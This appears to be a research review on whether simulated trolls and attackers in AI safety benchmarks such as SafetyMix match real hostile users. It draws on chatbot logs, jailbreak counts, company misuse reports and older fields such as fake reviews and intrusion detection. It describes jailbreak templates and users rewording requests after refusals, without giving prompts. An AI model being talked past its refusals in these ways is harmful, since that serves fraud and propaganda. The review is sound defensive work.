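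It is also possible to ask how many trolls would fit the data. Ratings in adversarial conversations contradicted the crowdworkers 32.6% of the time, compared with 28.3% in standard conversations. Suppose that 28.3% is just how often sincere people disagree with crowdworkers about a chatbot's replies. A troll who holds sincere opinions of this kind and flips 80% of them would contradict the crowdworkers 63.0% of the time. If a share t of the ratings in adversarial conversations came from such trolls, then

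28.3 + t × (63.0 − 28.3) = 32.6

which gives a t of about 12%. SafetyMix assumes 50%.

The true share could be lower, because hostile users may sincerely like replies that crowdworkers dislike. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that users in two other sets of chat logs tend to praise a model for going along with improper requests. The share could also be higher, because some trolls probably behaved politely and were put in the standard group, where their lies would be part of the 28.3%. Ju and colleagues made the noise level and other parameters adjustable, so anyone who finds a lower share more plausible can rerun the benchmark.

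These percentages don't show whether the same people lied repeatedly, because they pool all users. A few determined liars could produce the same averages as a large crowd of people who each click the wrong button now and then. User-based defences work much better against determined liars, so the next step is to check how one such defence performed on the real ratings.

### The same defence in both settings

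Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the BlenderBot users' likes and dislikes, with and without SafetyMix's user removal, which discards users whose labels fail the cross-check too often. The effect was much smaller than on the benchmark:

| | SafetyMix, ordinary trolls | BlenderBot 3 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Labels used for training | 200 | About 79,000 |
| What the model learns to judge | Safe or unsafe messages | Good or bad replies |
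| Error without a defence | 31% | 19.3% |
| Error with user removal | 23% | 18.0% |
| Share of the error removed | 26% | 7% |

Xu and colleagues report accuracy, which rose from 80.7% to 82.0%, and the table converts this to error. The two error measures still differ, because SafetyMix gives safe and unsafe messages equal weight, whereas Xu and colleagues count every test reply equally. They also excluded test replies on which the three crowdworkers disagreed.

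The amount of training data could also explain some of the difference. A few dozen lies can do a lot of harm in a set of 200 labels. When there are 79,000 labels, scattered errors partly cancel out before any filtering, so the filter has less damage to undo.

Real users also leave far fewer labels than the ten or so that each SafetyMix user supplies. In the BlenderBot data, only 19% of conversations contained any rating, and those that did had two or three on average. Some people returned for more conversations, but many will have left too few ratings to distinguish a liar from a person with odd tastes. A small gain from removing users could therefore mean either that liars were rare or that they were common but hard to identify.

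The 1.3-point gain may not be real. Xu and colleagues give no margin of error for it. They set aside 8% of the crowdworkers' annotations, about 1,800 messages, for testing. If the test replies came from that set, the gain amounts to at most two dozen replies. On a standard test set, accuracy at separating safe from unsafe messages rose only from 79.4% to 79.7%.

Paying for reliable labels helped far more than filtering unreliable ones. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' annotations reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings raised that to 89.2%. When Xu and colleagues varied the amount of paid data, about 1,900 crowdworker annotations were enough to reach 82.5% on the validation set, compared with 80.7% for all the user ratings. SafetyMix compares only ways of cleaning up users' labels, although buying better ones is the obvious alternative for a company with Meta's budget.

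### How much damage did the real ratings do?

On SafetyMix, ordinary trolls raise the error of an unprotected classifier from 4% to 31%. BlenderBot 3 has no equivalent figure, because nobody has a set of its ratings that excludes the liars. But Xu and colleagues retrained a smaller version of the chatbot in several ways and scored each by the share of its replies that their best reward model classified as good.

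| Training data added | Replies judged good |
|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 83.3% |
| Users' likes and dislikes, used directly | 85.1% |
| Labels from a reward model trained only on user ratings | 89.5% |
| Labels from a reward model trained on user ratings, crowdworker annotations and safety data | 90.4% |

Using the ratings directly made little difference. The score rose slightly, while the overlap with replies written by experts fell from 16.5 to 15.2. A reward model trained only on user ratings did nearly as well as the best one, and its labels raised the overlap slightly, to 16.8. The ratings probably would not have been so useful if lying had been as common and as damaging as in SafetyMix. However, the scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the reward model that assigned them was trained partly on the same ratings.

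For the full-sized chatbot, Xu and colleagues also used a precaution from SafetyMix, discarding favourable examples from users who had written unsafe messages during their conversations. This assumes that such users give less reliable feedback. Their data offer some support, since crowdworkers rated 81% of the replies liked in adversarial conversations as good, compared with 92% of those liked in standard ones. After three rounds of training, the share of the chatbot's replies that crowdworkers rated as good rose from 85.3% to 94.4%. Xu and colleagues did not train a version without the precaution, so its contribution is unknown.

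### Were the messages alike?

One way to judge whether SafetyMix's crowdsourced messages resemble those in a real deployment is to test the same classifier on both. Xu and colleagues did this with BlenderBot 3's safety classifier, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The classifier scored 93.6 on the standard messages and 86.2 on the adversarial messages in the crowdsourced collection that SafetyMix uses. It scored 84.0 and 80.5 on two other older test sets, and 51.4 on the deployment data.

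Xu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the difference between crowdworkers and the public. But the classifier was running during the deployment and replaced any reply it judged unsafe with a stock response, so the unsafe replies that reached users, and therefore the data, were the ones it had missed. If a chatbot writes 100 unsafe replies and its classifier blocks 90, only ten remain in the logs. A test on those ten would give the classifier a recall of zero, although it had caught 90% of the unsafe replies. The selection in the real data was less extreme, but it lowers the 51.4 by an unknown amount, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

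After Xu and colleagues retrained the classifier with annotated deployment data, its score on that kind of data rose to 98.4. Such a large improvement suggests that the missed messages shared patterns that the older datasets lacked, rather than being a random collection of hard cases. They write that retraining did not affect performance on the older public datasets. That is true of three of them, but the score fell from 86.2 to 78.7 on the crowdworkers' adversarial messages, which were written to imitate an attack.

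### Later work with the data

Meta released the conversations to other researchers. Xu and colleagues analysed only part of the full set in the paper, and their project page counts over 353,000 conversations and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. They also offer a version that excludes every user who set off the safety classifier. That version is suitable for training a better chatbot but useless for studying trolls.

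Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used the released data but studied signals such as the length and mood of users' next messages rather than deliberate ratings. They found that training a chatbot to prolong conversations could make it more controversial or unfriendly. Users can evidently teach a chatbot bad habits without giving false feedback, by staying longer when it is provocative. None of SafetyMix's user types represents this behavior.

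*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023), a direct follow-up to SafetyMix, appeared four months after Meta's release and went back to scripted users. Ilagan simulated 50 users and 200 messages, with five users labelling each message. Trolls made up 50% or 90% of the users and corrupted 80% or 95% of their labels. Ilagan's method, latent class analysis, groups messages that users label in similar patterns and estimates how each user treats each group. A troll who reliably gives the wrong answer is then as informative as a helper, because the method can reverse the troll's answers. The method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90% of the users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels. When the trolls answered at random instead, it was sometimes less accurate than a simple majority vote.

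This method wouldn't work on the existing BlenderBot ratings because it needs several people to label the same message. Each BlenderBot reply appeared in one person's private conversation, and usually only that person could rate it. Ilagan notes that asking users to check one another's examples would add to their work and raise privacy concerns.

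## What do hostile users do in other chatbot deployments?

In March 2016, six years before BlenderBot 3, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter. Within a day, Tay was posting abuse. According to PCWorld, Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Lee didn't explain how the attack worked, but many people believed that the attackers had used a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it, and that Tay then learned some of the phrases.

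Tay is a single old case, and the explanation of how it went wrong is partly guesswork. But it contradicts two assumptions behind scripts like SafetyMix's: that the people who write the list of attacks can think of the important ones, and that attackers act independently, as SafetyMix's trolls do.

### How common is hostility?

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) counts hostile messages in 777,453 English conversations from the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M. Users talked to 25 models between April and August 2023, on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, and on a demonstration page for a model called Vicuna.

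Zeng and colleagues used two detectors. The first was a set of about 90 word patterns for insults, threats, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and other pressure on the assistant. The second was OpenAI's moderation classifier, which detects toxic content regardless of its target. The two classified about 97% of the users' messages the same way, but only because most messages are harmless and neither detector flagged them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.12, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

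They disagreed because they measure different things. A jailbreak prompt can be perfectly polite, so the moderation classifier misses it. A user who asks for a racist joke sets off the classifier without being hostile to the chatbot at all. Zeng and colleagues had a language model judge samples of the flagged messages, and used the results to estimate how many were real mistreatment of the assistant. In outline, the calculation is:

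| Which detector flagged the message | Messages | Share that was real mistreatment | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |
| Moderation classifier only (harassment or hate) | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |

That is about 13,500 of 1.5 million messages, or 0.90%. Half of the simulated users in SafetyMix are hostile, and Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of BlenderBot 3's participants as adversarial or toxic. The three figures count different things (messages, simulated users and real participants), but the gap is so wide that making half the users hostile looks like a poor default for an ordinary chatbot.

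The 0.90% could still be much too low. One member of the team read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four cases of mistreatment, broadly defined. That sample is far too small for a reliable rate, but if about one in seven unflagged messages were hostile, the missed cases would greatly outnumber the counted ones. The 0.90% could also be too high to represent other deployments. Zeng and colleagues warn that people visit a model-comparison site to probe and test chatbots, and that the study's rates don't describe deployments in general.

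### Each chatbot attracts its own users

Harassment rates differed widely between models. The moderation classifier found harassment in 0.54% of conversations with claude-1, an early Anthropic model, and in 7.21% of those with fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. The difference could mean either that some models provoke people or that some attract hostile people.

To separate the two explanations, Zeng and colleagues compared users' first messages with their later ones. Harassment rates ranged across models from 0.20% to 7.03% in first messages, and from 0.34% to 2.26% in later ones, so most of the difference between models existed before the models replied. The lowest first-message rate is based on only six messages, and many first messages were duplicates, but a fifteenfold gap remained after the team removed these. The dataset doesn't record whether users had picked the model or were comparing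 two anonymous ones, so it isn't clear how far hostile people seek out certain models, and how far the same people write differently to models they expect to be permissive.

Either way, this contradicts the assumption that one attacker mix can represent every chatbot. The difference in hostile share also affects how useful a filter would be on each model. Imagine a filter that catches 90% of hostile conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the others. In 10,000 conversations with a hostile share of 0.54%, it would catch 49 hostile conversations and wrongly flag 199 others, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. With a hostile share of 7.21%, it would catch 649 and wrongly flag 186, so nearly four out of five flags would be correct.

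### When users turn hostile

Coercion becomes less common after the first message, while abuse becomes more common later in the conversation. Zeng and colleagues' word patterns for coercion, which cover jailbreaks, aggressive demands and false claims of authority, matched 1.14% of first messages, 0.53% of second messages and 0.74% of twelfth messages. Their patterns for insults, threats and profanity matched 0.84% of first messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. Abuse also rose within conversations that had at least twelve user messages, from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth, so the increase does not appear to come only from hostile users staying longer.

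These are raw matches, and many are false alarms. The language model classified 82% of the sampled jailbreak matches as real, but only 30% of the insults and 12% of the profanity, so the jailbreak pattern is more trustworthy than the rise in anger. If both patterns are real, people tend to arrive with a jailbreak already prepared and become abusive when a conversation goes badly. A SafetyMix troll follows one rule from first message to last, which makes it a tolerable model of users who arrive with a jailbreak but a bad model of those who turn abusive, since they may start as helpers.

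The chatbot's replies may also affect whether users are hostile. The word patterns matched 3.16% of users' next messages after a reply that contained an apology, compared with 1.66% after other replies. When Zeng and colleagues adjusted for refusals, the length of the previous reply and similar factors, the odds of a hostile message were 1.56 times as high after an apology. The odds were 1.25 times as high when they also adjusted for whether the user was already hostile. The association was stronger when they measured hostility with the moderation classifier.

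This evidence doesn't prove that apologies annoy people, because chatbots apologise when something has gone wrong, and that alone may anger users. Across models, the relationship reverses, and models that apologised more received less hostility after their replies. But if replies do affect hostility, changing the chatbot also changes how many attackers it faces, and a benchmark with fixed shares of attackers would not reflect this.

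Even people with a record of abuse don't abuse every chatbot they use. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users who had recently had toxic comments removed to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour. About 21% of the conversations included some hostility, and the figure was as low as 11% for some styles of chatbot. Only 12% of the people they contacted responded, so the angriest may have stayed away. *Taming toxic talk* also cites earlier research on Reddit, in which more than two-thirds of the accounts that posted extremely toxic comments did so only occasionally.

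This weakens the case for user-based defences, which rely on bad users behaving consistently. But a user's past is still some evidence, since Foote and colleagues found that previously hostile participants were less likely to have positive conversations with the chatbot.

### Copied attacks

Many jailbreak attempts were exact copies. Zeng and colleagues' patterns flagged 6,403 messages as jailbreaks, but these contained only 2,199 distinct texts, and one template accounted for 191 of the messages. The dataset has no user identifiers, so 191 people may have pasted it once each, or a few people may have pasted it repeatedly.

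On this evidence, a large part of what real users send is copied, so a benchmark that replays known attacks is more realistic than it may look. But copying contradicts the assumption that attacks succeed or fail independently. Suppose that 191 attempts each have a 10% chance of getting past a filter. If they are independent, about 19 will succeed, and the number will almost certainly lie between 7 and 31. If they are all the same prompt and the filter treats identical prompts identically, either all 191 succeed or none do. The average is 19 in both cases, so a benchmark score based on averages can't distinguish a steady low rate of successful attacks from a small chance that many succeed at once.

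Copying may also help to explain why attacks look so ordinary. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared jailbreak attempts with normal conversations in a sample of about 104,000, drawn from 2.2 million conversations in six collections. It used twelve measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary and how well the text compresses. Only three of the 36 comparisons showed more than a negligible difference. The largest difference was in length. Ignoring ties, a message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if length didn't differ.

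If this is right, simple scripted attacks may be closer to real ones than security researchers tend to assume. But the labels are a serious weakness. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the assistant's toxicity scores passed 0.5, as a failed one if only the user's did, and as normal otherwise. This rule counts swearing at a chatbot and getting a rude reply as a successful jailbreak, and it may treat a user who politely talks the chatbot into giving dangerous instructions as normal. Zeng and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts often contain nothing toxic, so Creo and colleagues' "normal" group probably includes many of the attacks they wanted to study. The two studies also aren't independent, since almost half of the 2.2 million conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

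Creo and colleagues also looked at people with a special interest in breaking chatbots. They used conversations from organised red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON and from ShareGPT, a now discontinued site where people posted their strangest exchanges with ChatGPT. Differences in complexity between these groups and the general public were mostly small or negligible. The researchers read a sample of conversations from these communities and found that most were general questions or tests of what the model could do, rather than attacks. These were probably preparation for a later attempt, a stage that a scripted attacker skips if it attacks from the first message. Text measures also don't capture any work that went into a prompt before its author shared it, and someone who pastes a shared prompt needs no skill.

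In WildChat, a large collection of dated chat logs, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed roughly constant over time, while the chatbot's toxicity fell in June 2023. Creo and colleagues attribute the fall to a model update, and doubt that attackers and defenders are in an arms race. This supports simulating attackers with scripts that don't respond to the defence, at least for casual users. However, the study would have missed anyone who responded to the update by removing toxic words from their prompts, because they would have moved into the "normal" group.

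### What banned users wanted

Chat logs seldom show what a hostile user hoped to achieve. AI companies learn more when they investigate accounts before banning them, and some publish what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance scammers in Cambodia who were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and covert propaganda operations linked to Russia and China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes state espionage, data theft for ransom, and a French-speaking activist who built a search engine for the personal details of political opponents.

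These people wanted the model to work well for them. A spy who asks for working malware has no obvious reason to rate good code badly, and might give honest feedback. The only goal of SafetyMix's trolls is the wrong label, so they resemble vandals and perhaps saboteurs, but hardly the users in these reports.

Several hostile users carried on after a refusal. In October 2025 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. A benchmark would record the refusal as a success for the defence. The harm in this case was small, since the posts OpenAI found had almost no audience.

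Other users changed their requests. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The same user had Claude write criteria for scoring journalists' articles. When Claude pointed out that the criteria gave weight to politics, the user relabelled them in neutral terms and kept the scoring. Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The same criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with a single method, changed only slightly for each target, so one attacker can both keep trying new approaches and reuse an old one.

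Bans did not always end an operation. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), a Russian propaganda operation came back after the company exposed it in October 2024, and it also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more and more malicious users appear to combine several models. A test of one chatbot can't measure the harm that its users go on to do with another.

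### Shared work and stolen identities

SafetyMix treats each user as one person with one record. Some attackers in the company reports acted under other customers' records by stealing their API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and rotated between them so that the malicious requests blended in with the owners' traffic. A defence based on users' histories would classify the attacker as a mostly honest customer, and might penalise the victim of the theft.

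Honest people can also work for an attacker without knowing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that ran a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation and did their research in good faith. An attacker mix that classes everyone as either honest or malicious leaves out people like these researchers.

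The damage may depend on things outside the chatbot, such as the size of the poster's following. In another Russian-linked operation, one ChatGPT prompt produced seven short posts, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Counting these posts as six successful attacks would be accurate but would give almost no idea of their effect.

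### How the mix changed within a year

Anthropic staff also analysed a larger group of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). They scored each account on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

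A fixed mix based on the first six months would therefore have been out of date by the end of the year. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise. The attackers' methods changed less than their risk scores did. The most common techniques stayed much the same, and the median account used the model for 16 techniques in each half of the year. A list of attack types may therefore stay useful for longer than the share assigned to each type.

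All of these cases come from accounts that a company caught and chose to write about, so they can show that a behaviour exists but not how common it is. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Guru and colleagues picked the 832 accounts because they knew enough about them to classify their techniques. Companies have little reason to write about someone who gave up after one refusal, so the reports probably exaggerate how persistent and inventive malicious users are. They also omit everyone who escaped detection, and those people may be more skilled than the ones who were caught.

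Benchmark designers could supply some of what a fixed attacker mix leaves out by lowering the hostile share, choosing a different share for each model and its audience, and revising it every few months. Copying and coordination are harder to add, because they are relations between users, and a table of types and shares describes users one at a time. Goals are even harder to add. A troll who wants to spoil the training data and a fraudster who wants a good translation may both count as malicious, but only the troll has a reason to lie about the quality of the reply.

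## What happens when simulated and real attackers are compared directly?

Chat logs show what hostile users do, but there is rarely a scripted version of the same behaviour to compare them with. In a few other fields, researchers have had both versions and could test them in the same way. The clearest case is fake reviews, some written by people taking part in an experiment and others by people who apparently wanted to mislead customers.

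### Paid fakes and Yelp's fakes

In 2011, Ott and colleagues paid 400 crowdworkers a dollar each to write a glowing review of a Chicago hotel, as if they worked in its marketing department. They mixed these with 400 five-star reviews from Tripadvisor, which they treated as genuine. A classifier using only single words and two-word phrases could tell the two kinds apart with about 90% accuracy.

Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, repeated this experiment and then tried the same method on the business-review site Yelp. Yelp has a secret filter that moves suspicious reviews to a separate public list. The researchers counted the filtered reviews as fake and the rest as genuine. To match the earlier experiment, they used equal numbers of fake and genuine positive reviews of popular Chicago hotels.

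| Fakes used for training | Fakes used for testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | Paid | 88.8% |
| Filtered by Yelp | Filtered by Yelp | 67.6% |
| Paid | Filtered by Yelp | 53–55% |

On Yelp, a detector trained on paid fakes did little better than a coin toss, which would score 50%. It found only about a third of the filtered reviews. Even a detector trained on Yelp's own data made nearly three times as many errors as one would expect from results on paid fakes.

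The crowdworkers' fake reviews were easy to catch because their word frequencies were very different from those in genuine reviews. The reviews Yelp filtered had nearly the same vocabulary as the unfiltered ones, though they overused some words, such as "us", "price" and "feel". Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers knew little about the hotels and had no reason to try hard, whereas someone promoting a real business knows it well and wants to be believed.

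The obvious objection is that Yelp's filter makes mistakes. Perhaps the detector was right and the labels were wrong. A short calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose that paid and real fakes read alike, so that a detector trained on paid fakes is 88.8% accurate on Yelp too, but that a share e of Yelp's labels are wrong at random. The measured accuracy would be

0.888 × (1 − e) + 0.112 × e = 0.888 − 0.776e

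Random errors would have to affect about 44% of the labels to bring this down to 55%. A detector that reads only the text could then agree with Yelp's labels at most 56% of the time, but the one trained on Yelp's data reached 67.6%. Random errors therefore can't explain both results, though systematic errors might. If the filter mostly catches clumsy reviews by sincere newcomers, a detector could learn to spot those without learning anything about fakes.

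The same problem affects the best result in the study. Mukherjee and colleagues added five facts about each reviewer's habits, such as the largest number of reviews posted in one day and how similar the reviews were to one another. Accuracy rose from 64% to 85% for hotels and from 68% to 86% for restaurants. They take this as a sign that Yelp's filter relies on behaviour and works reasonably well. They may also have partly reconstructed the filter, which would raise accuracy whether or not the filter catches the right people.

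The value of these habits could not have been measured with the paid fake reviews, because each crowdworker wrote one review and had no history. Any benchmark built from such reviews could compare only detectors that read text. SafetyMix has the opposite bias and favours defences that look at a user's record.

### Misspellings that people use

People who want to get an insult past a filter often disguise the spelling, and several programs simulate this. TextBugger swaps or replaces letters to imitate typing errors, while VIPER and DeepWordBug substitute accented or lookalike characters. *Perturbations in the Wild*, by Le, Lee and colleagues, tested whether people really use the spellings these programs produce. The study used each program to generate every distortion it could of more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for them in 34 million online news comments.

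They also built a program, ANTHRO, that uses only spellings people have posted online. It collects them from 18 million sentences, groups them by sound, and picks the one that most confuses the classifier. The table shows how often each program's spellings turned up in the news comments, and how often its attacks fooled a toxic-comment detector. The clean-up removes accents, replaces lookalike characters and corrects spelling.

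| Program | Spellings found in comments | Attack success rate | Success rate after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 0.1% | 100% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.3% | 52% | 2% |
| TextBugger | 7% | 77% | 68% |
| ANTHRO | 56% | 84% | 80% |

The clean-up barely helped against spellings that people had used, but an engineer who tested only against VIPER would conclude that it nearly solves the problem. That engineer would also conclude that the detector is defenceless, but nearly all of VIPER's spellings were absent from the comments, so its 100% measures an attack that few people seem to make.

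TextBugger is a better substitute for real attackers, but it still makes the defence look more effective than it is. Averaged over six tests, TextBugger and ANTHRO both succeeded about 81% of the time without the spelling corrector. The corrector reduced TextBugger's success rate to 66% and ANTHRO's to 74%, so the reduction was about twice as large for artificial typos as for human spellings. Correctors and typo programs rely on similar rules, such as swapping neighbouring letters, whereas people also repeat letters, add hyphens and put capitals in odd places.

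ANTHRO is still a simulated attacker. People supplied the spellings, but a program chose which to use and could query the classifier many times. Not all of those people were trying to evade a filter either. Someone who writes "democRATs", for example, probably wants readers to notice the spelling. Le and colleagues therefore have good evidence about which distortions exist and how well a defence works against them, but little about how much abuse would get through in practice.

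### Language models that imitate attackers

Training a language model on attacks that people have written is another way to make a simulated attacker more realistic. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a model prepares a classifier for human attacks better than word-swapping programs do.

Sinha and colleagues tested a classifier that reads a passage and decides whether a sentence follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers had written sentences to fool such classifiers in three rounds, each against a more robust classifier than the last. Sinha and colleagues trained their classifier on human attacks from the first round and synthetic attacks based on that round, then tested it on human attacks from the other two.

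Two of the synthetic methods, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, replace the words that matter most to the classifier. The researchers created the imitations by training T5, an older language model, to write sentences like the first-round attacks. One version only imitates those attacks, while the other also steers each word choice so that the sentence keeps its intended label.

| Training data | Accuracy, round 2 attacks | Accuracy, round 3 attacks |
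|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from round 1 only | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| With TextFooler | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| With BERT-Attack | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| With imitation | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| With steered imitation | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Swapping words made the classifier worse in round 2 and only slightly better in round 3, while imitation helped in both. But the classifier started at the level of guessing, which would score about 33% with three equally common answers, and improved to only somewhat above that.

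Attack programs are usually rated by how often they succeed. By that measure, TextFooler would have ranked above the imitations, even though training on its attacks was of little use against the human attackers. TextFooler fooled the classifier trained on round 1 in 98% of cases, compared with 87% and 88% for the imitations and 67% and 71% for the human attacks from the later rounds. Its success rate would thus have overstated the damage from these human attackers. The rates cover only attacks with correct labels. When Sinha and colleagues checked a sample, nearly half of TextFooler's examples had the wrong label, because changing a word had changed the right answer.

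Imitation needs a fair number of real attacks, which seriously limits its use for a company that has seen only a few. With 500 human examples, the simple version improved the classifier's accuracy in one later round and reduced it in the other. With about 1,000, it improved accuracy in both. The gains were also much smaller on a second task, detecting hate speech. On the last round of attacks, the steered version raised the score from 0.77 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A difference that small could easily be luck.

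The human attackers here were recruits following instructions rather than people with a grudge or a business to run, so even the "real" attacks were partly simulated. Their attacks were also fixed texts. Nobody tried to fool the improved classifiers, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that people might adapt to them.

T5 is also far weaker than current language models. The researchers chose a model no better at the task than the classifier so that any improvement would come from the imitation and not from extra knowledge. The study therefore doesn't show the limit of how well a language model can substitute for a human attacker. It does give a reason to test directly whether simulated attackers resemble human ones, since the classifier learned least about human attackers from the program with the highest success rate.

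### Human mistakes and random flips

Two image datasets make it possible to check whether random label flips are a fair imitation of real mistakes.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid three crowdworkers to label each of 50,000 small photographs from a standard collection with ten classes, such as "truck", "cat" and "ship". Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and taking the majority label reduced this to 9%. The researchers also made a hard version by choosing a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one. The mistakes in this version were all made by real workers, but selecting them artificially raised the error rate to 40%.

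As one would expect, people confused animals with other animals, and swapped trucks and cars about 25% to 30% of the time. Random flips at a 40% error rate would leave 60% of trucks with the right label and spread the rest evenly over nine wrong ones, about 4.4% each, so the right label would be nearly 14 times as common as any wrong one. If 30% of trucks were labeled "automobile" at the same error rate, the right label would be only twice as common as that wrong one, and it would be much harder for a model to learn to tell trucks from cars.

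The errors also depended on the photograph, not just its class, as a blurry truck is easier to mistake for a car than a sharp one. A transition matrix like SafetyMix's therefore can't describe these errors exactly. Wei and colleagues trained classifiers with many methods designed to withstand bad labels, and found that performance differed consistently between human and synthetic errors. They conclude that human errors pose difficulties that synthetic ones don't.

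Label errors from the web also differ from random flips. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) searched Google for images of each class in two collections and had three to five people check whether each result matched its label. They then built pairs of training sets with the same share of errors, from 0% to 80%. They introduced errors into one set by randomly changing the labels of correct images, and into the other by keeping the labels but replacing the images with mislabelled ones from the search.

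A search for "ladybug" might return a toy ladybug, which looks like a real one but belongs to none of the collection's classes. Random mislabelling might label a ladybug as a piano. The web errors therefore looked more like correct examples, and they could show objects outside the collection's classes, which randomly changing labels would not introduce.

Small changes to a simulated attacker's script can affect results as much as switching to a real attacker. Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with synthetic errors reached opposite conclusions about whether neural networks can tolerate many wrong labels, because the errors followed slightly different distributions.

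The results on ranking are more encouraging. Jiang and colleagues' training method, which gives suspicious examples less influence and blends pairs of images, beat the alternatives on both random and web errors. This suggests that the method that performs best on random flips can also perform best on realistic errors, though the researchers designed the method themselves and had an incentive to tune it for both. Because none of the errors in either dataset was an attack, the comparison supports a claim about careless users but not about trolls.

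### Simulated traffic on a simulated air base

Computer security researchers argued about realism long before chatbots. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for attacks, for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Real network records would have exposed private messages, so the laboratory simulated both the attackers and the ordinary users. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the 1999 version, which imitated a government site with hundreds of users and included more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The paper reports fewer than ten false alarms a day.

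McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) that the laboratory had published no evidence that its artificial traffic would set off false alarms as often as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of harmless traffic that looks suspicious, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from faulty software. The simulated base also had very little traffic, probably averaging a few tens of kilobits per second in the 1998 data, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500.

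The mix of attacks was just as doubtful. Scans for weak points were by far the most common hostile activity in practice, but they made up only about a fifth of the simulated attacks in 1998. An overall detection rate based on that mix was therefore unlikely to match performance in the field. McHugh argued that anyone who uses an artificial environment has to show that it did not affect the outcome, and that the laboratory had run no pilot study to do so. McHugh did not claim to know that the results were wrong.

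Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, ran part of the missing check. They began with a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It examines a single byte of each packet that opens a connection and raises an alarm if that byte's value was absent from the training data. The best version, which reads one part of the sender's address, caught 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, which would have made it competitive with the top systems in the 1999 evaluation.

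It worked because the simulation's attack-free training traffic contained only 29 outside addresses, so almost any new address belonged to an attacker. Traffic from a real university server contained 24,924, and new ones kept appearing. Mahoney and Chan then mixed the university's traffic into the simulation, left the simulated attacks unchanged, and retested the detectors.

| Detector | Attacks caught, simulated traffic | Attacks caught, mixed traffic |
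|---|---|---|
| NETAD | 128 | 41 |
| LERAD | 87 | 30 |
| One-byte detector | 79 | 0 |
| PHAD | 51 | 23 |
| ALAD | 47 | 12 |
| SPADE | 6 | 1 |

Every detector lost more than half of its catches, so the simulation was a poor guide to performance. But the five serious detectors stayed in the same order, so an engineer choosing the best of them would have picked the same one from either test. The one-byte detector would have come third out of six on simulated traffic but last on the more realistic mixture, because it depended entirely on a flaw in the simulation. An unrealistic test can still rank candidates correctly if they all benefit from its flaws to a similar degree, but a candidate that benefits much more than the others can rank far too high.

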